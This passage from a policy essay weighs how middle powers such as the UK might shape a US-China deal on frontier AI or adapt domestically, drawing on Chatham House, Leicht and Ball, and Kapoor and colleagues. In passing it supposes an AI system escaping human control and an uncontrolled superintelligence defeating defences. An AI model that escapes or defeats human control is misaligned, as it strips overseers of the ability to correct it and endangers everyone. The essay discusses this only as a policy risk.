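Most governments have very little influence over what two rivals agree but a good deal over whether they themselves sign a treaty, so twelve to one is less decisive than it sounds. The United Kingdom may be an exception, because it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to pursue guardrails against losing control of AI, which it says requires the support of both powers. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK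 drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate. The two recommendations are compatible if the middle powers use their meetings to develop tests and inspection methods that Washington and Beijing could adopt.

Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment could also add pressure. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade if that is what it takes to get a mutual deal. If the restrictions included chipmaking equipment, Washington would want help from the Netherlands and Japan, which could ask for something in return.

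Whether a deal would serve the countries left out of it depends on what the two agreed.

| Possible deal | Gain for other countries | Cost to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow or halt frontier training | Much less risk of catastrophe | Better models arrive later |
| Both test models and report incidents to each other | Somewhat safer models | No right to see the results |
| Both continue, but stop anyone else from catching up | Fewer dangerous developers | Lasting dependence on two suppliers |
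| They trade chips and leave safety vague | Very little | A faster race and no say in it |

A halt would help everyone, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would not spare countries that had missed the negotiations. The deals that look more likely now would do less for other countries. In an analysis of the aftermath of a Trump-Xi meeting, the research institute ORF Middle East concluded that a bargain over computing power that left governance vague would widen the gap between the two powers and everyone else. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) had already warned that once the two settled on a path, other countries might have little room to choose their own. According to Chatham House, poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules after the 2008 crisis and had to live with them anyway.

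Scher and colleagues would accept much of this exclusion for the sake of speed. They argue that their agreement would be most flexible if few parties ran it, and they expect its council to admit other states mainly if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. A country that wanted a seat would have to offer something, and a tested inspectorate might be enough. Even an excellent agreement between the United States and China would leave work for other countries, since two governments worried about superintelligence might not address fraud in Kenya or a faulty medical system in Portugal.

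### Adapting at home

A government could instead take AI progress as given and concentrate on coping with it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race middle powers can still win is adapting frontier AI to their own economies and public services. A summary from the Foundation for American Innovation lists what these countries would have to work out: how to secure lasting access to imported models, how to reform the state to use them, which bottleneck in the AI economy to occupy, and how to support citizens when income moves from wages to capital and from their country to the countries that build AI.

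Leicht also makes a safety argument. A European government that fears misuse can't do much about how Americans train models, so it has more reason to pay for defences, and Europe's rearmament offers money and a political opening to do so. He thinks this could also help Europe regain influence over frontier development, because a country that has become rich and useful through AI will have more to bargain with.

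Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want countries to adapt, but for different reasons. They expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly but its effects on society to arrive more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think societies need defences that don't depend on aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. They want institutions reformed as well as protected. For example, they think that if AI finds medicines faster, regulators should look for ways to speed up drug trials safely.

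The two groups disagree about urgency. Leicht fears that a few months' lead could grow into a permanent advantage, so countries that adapt slowly may never catch up. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions will set the pace of change, which would leave more time to reform them. They accept that slowing down can buy useful time, but criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe.

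Neither kind of adaptation would do much against a system that had escaped human control and could defeat the defences. Anyone who thinks that outcome is likely will think adaptation prepares for the wrong disaster. Leicht would answer that a middle power can't prevent it anyway and should work on what it can change. That is hard to dispute for one government acting alone, but it assumes the futility argument and so depends on that argument's premises.

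In practice the choice is less stark, because much of what a modest treaty would require is joint adaptation. A hospital that reports AI failures to its own ministry could warn hospitals abroad with little extra effort. But a treaty that demands a halt would conflict with Leicht's plan for middle powers to build themselves into the American supply chain, because that would give them a stake in its growth.
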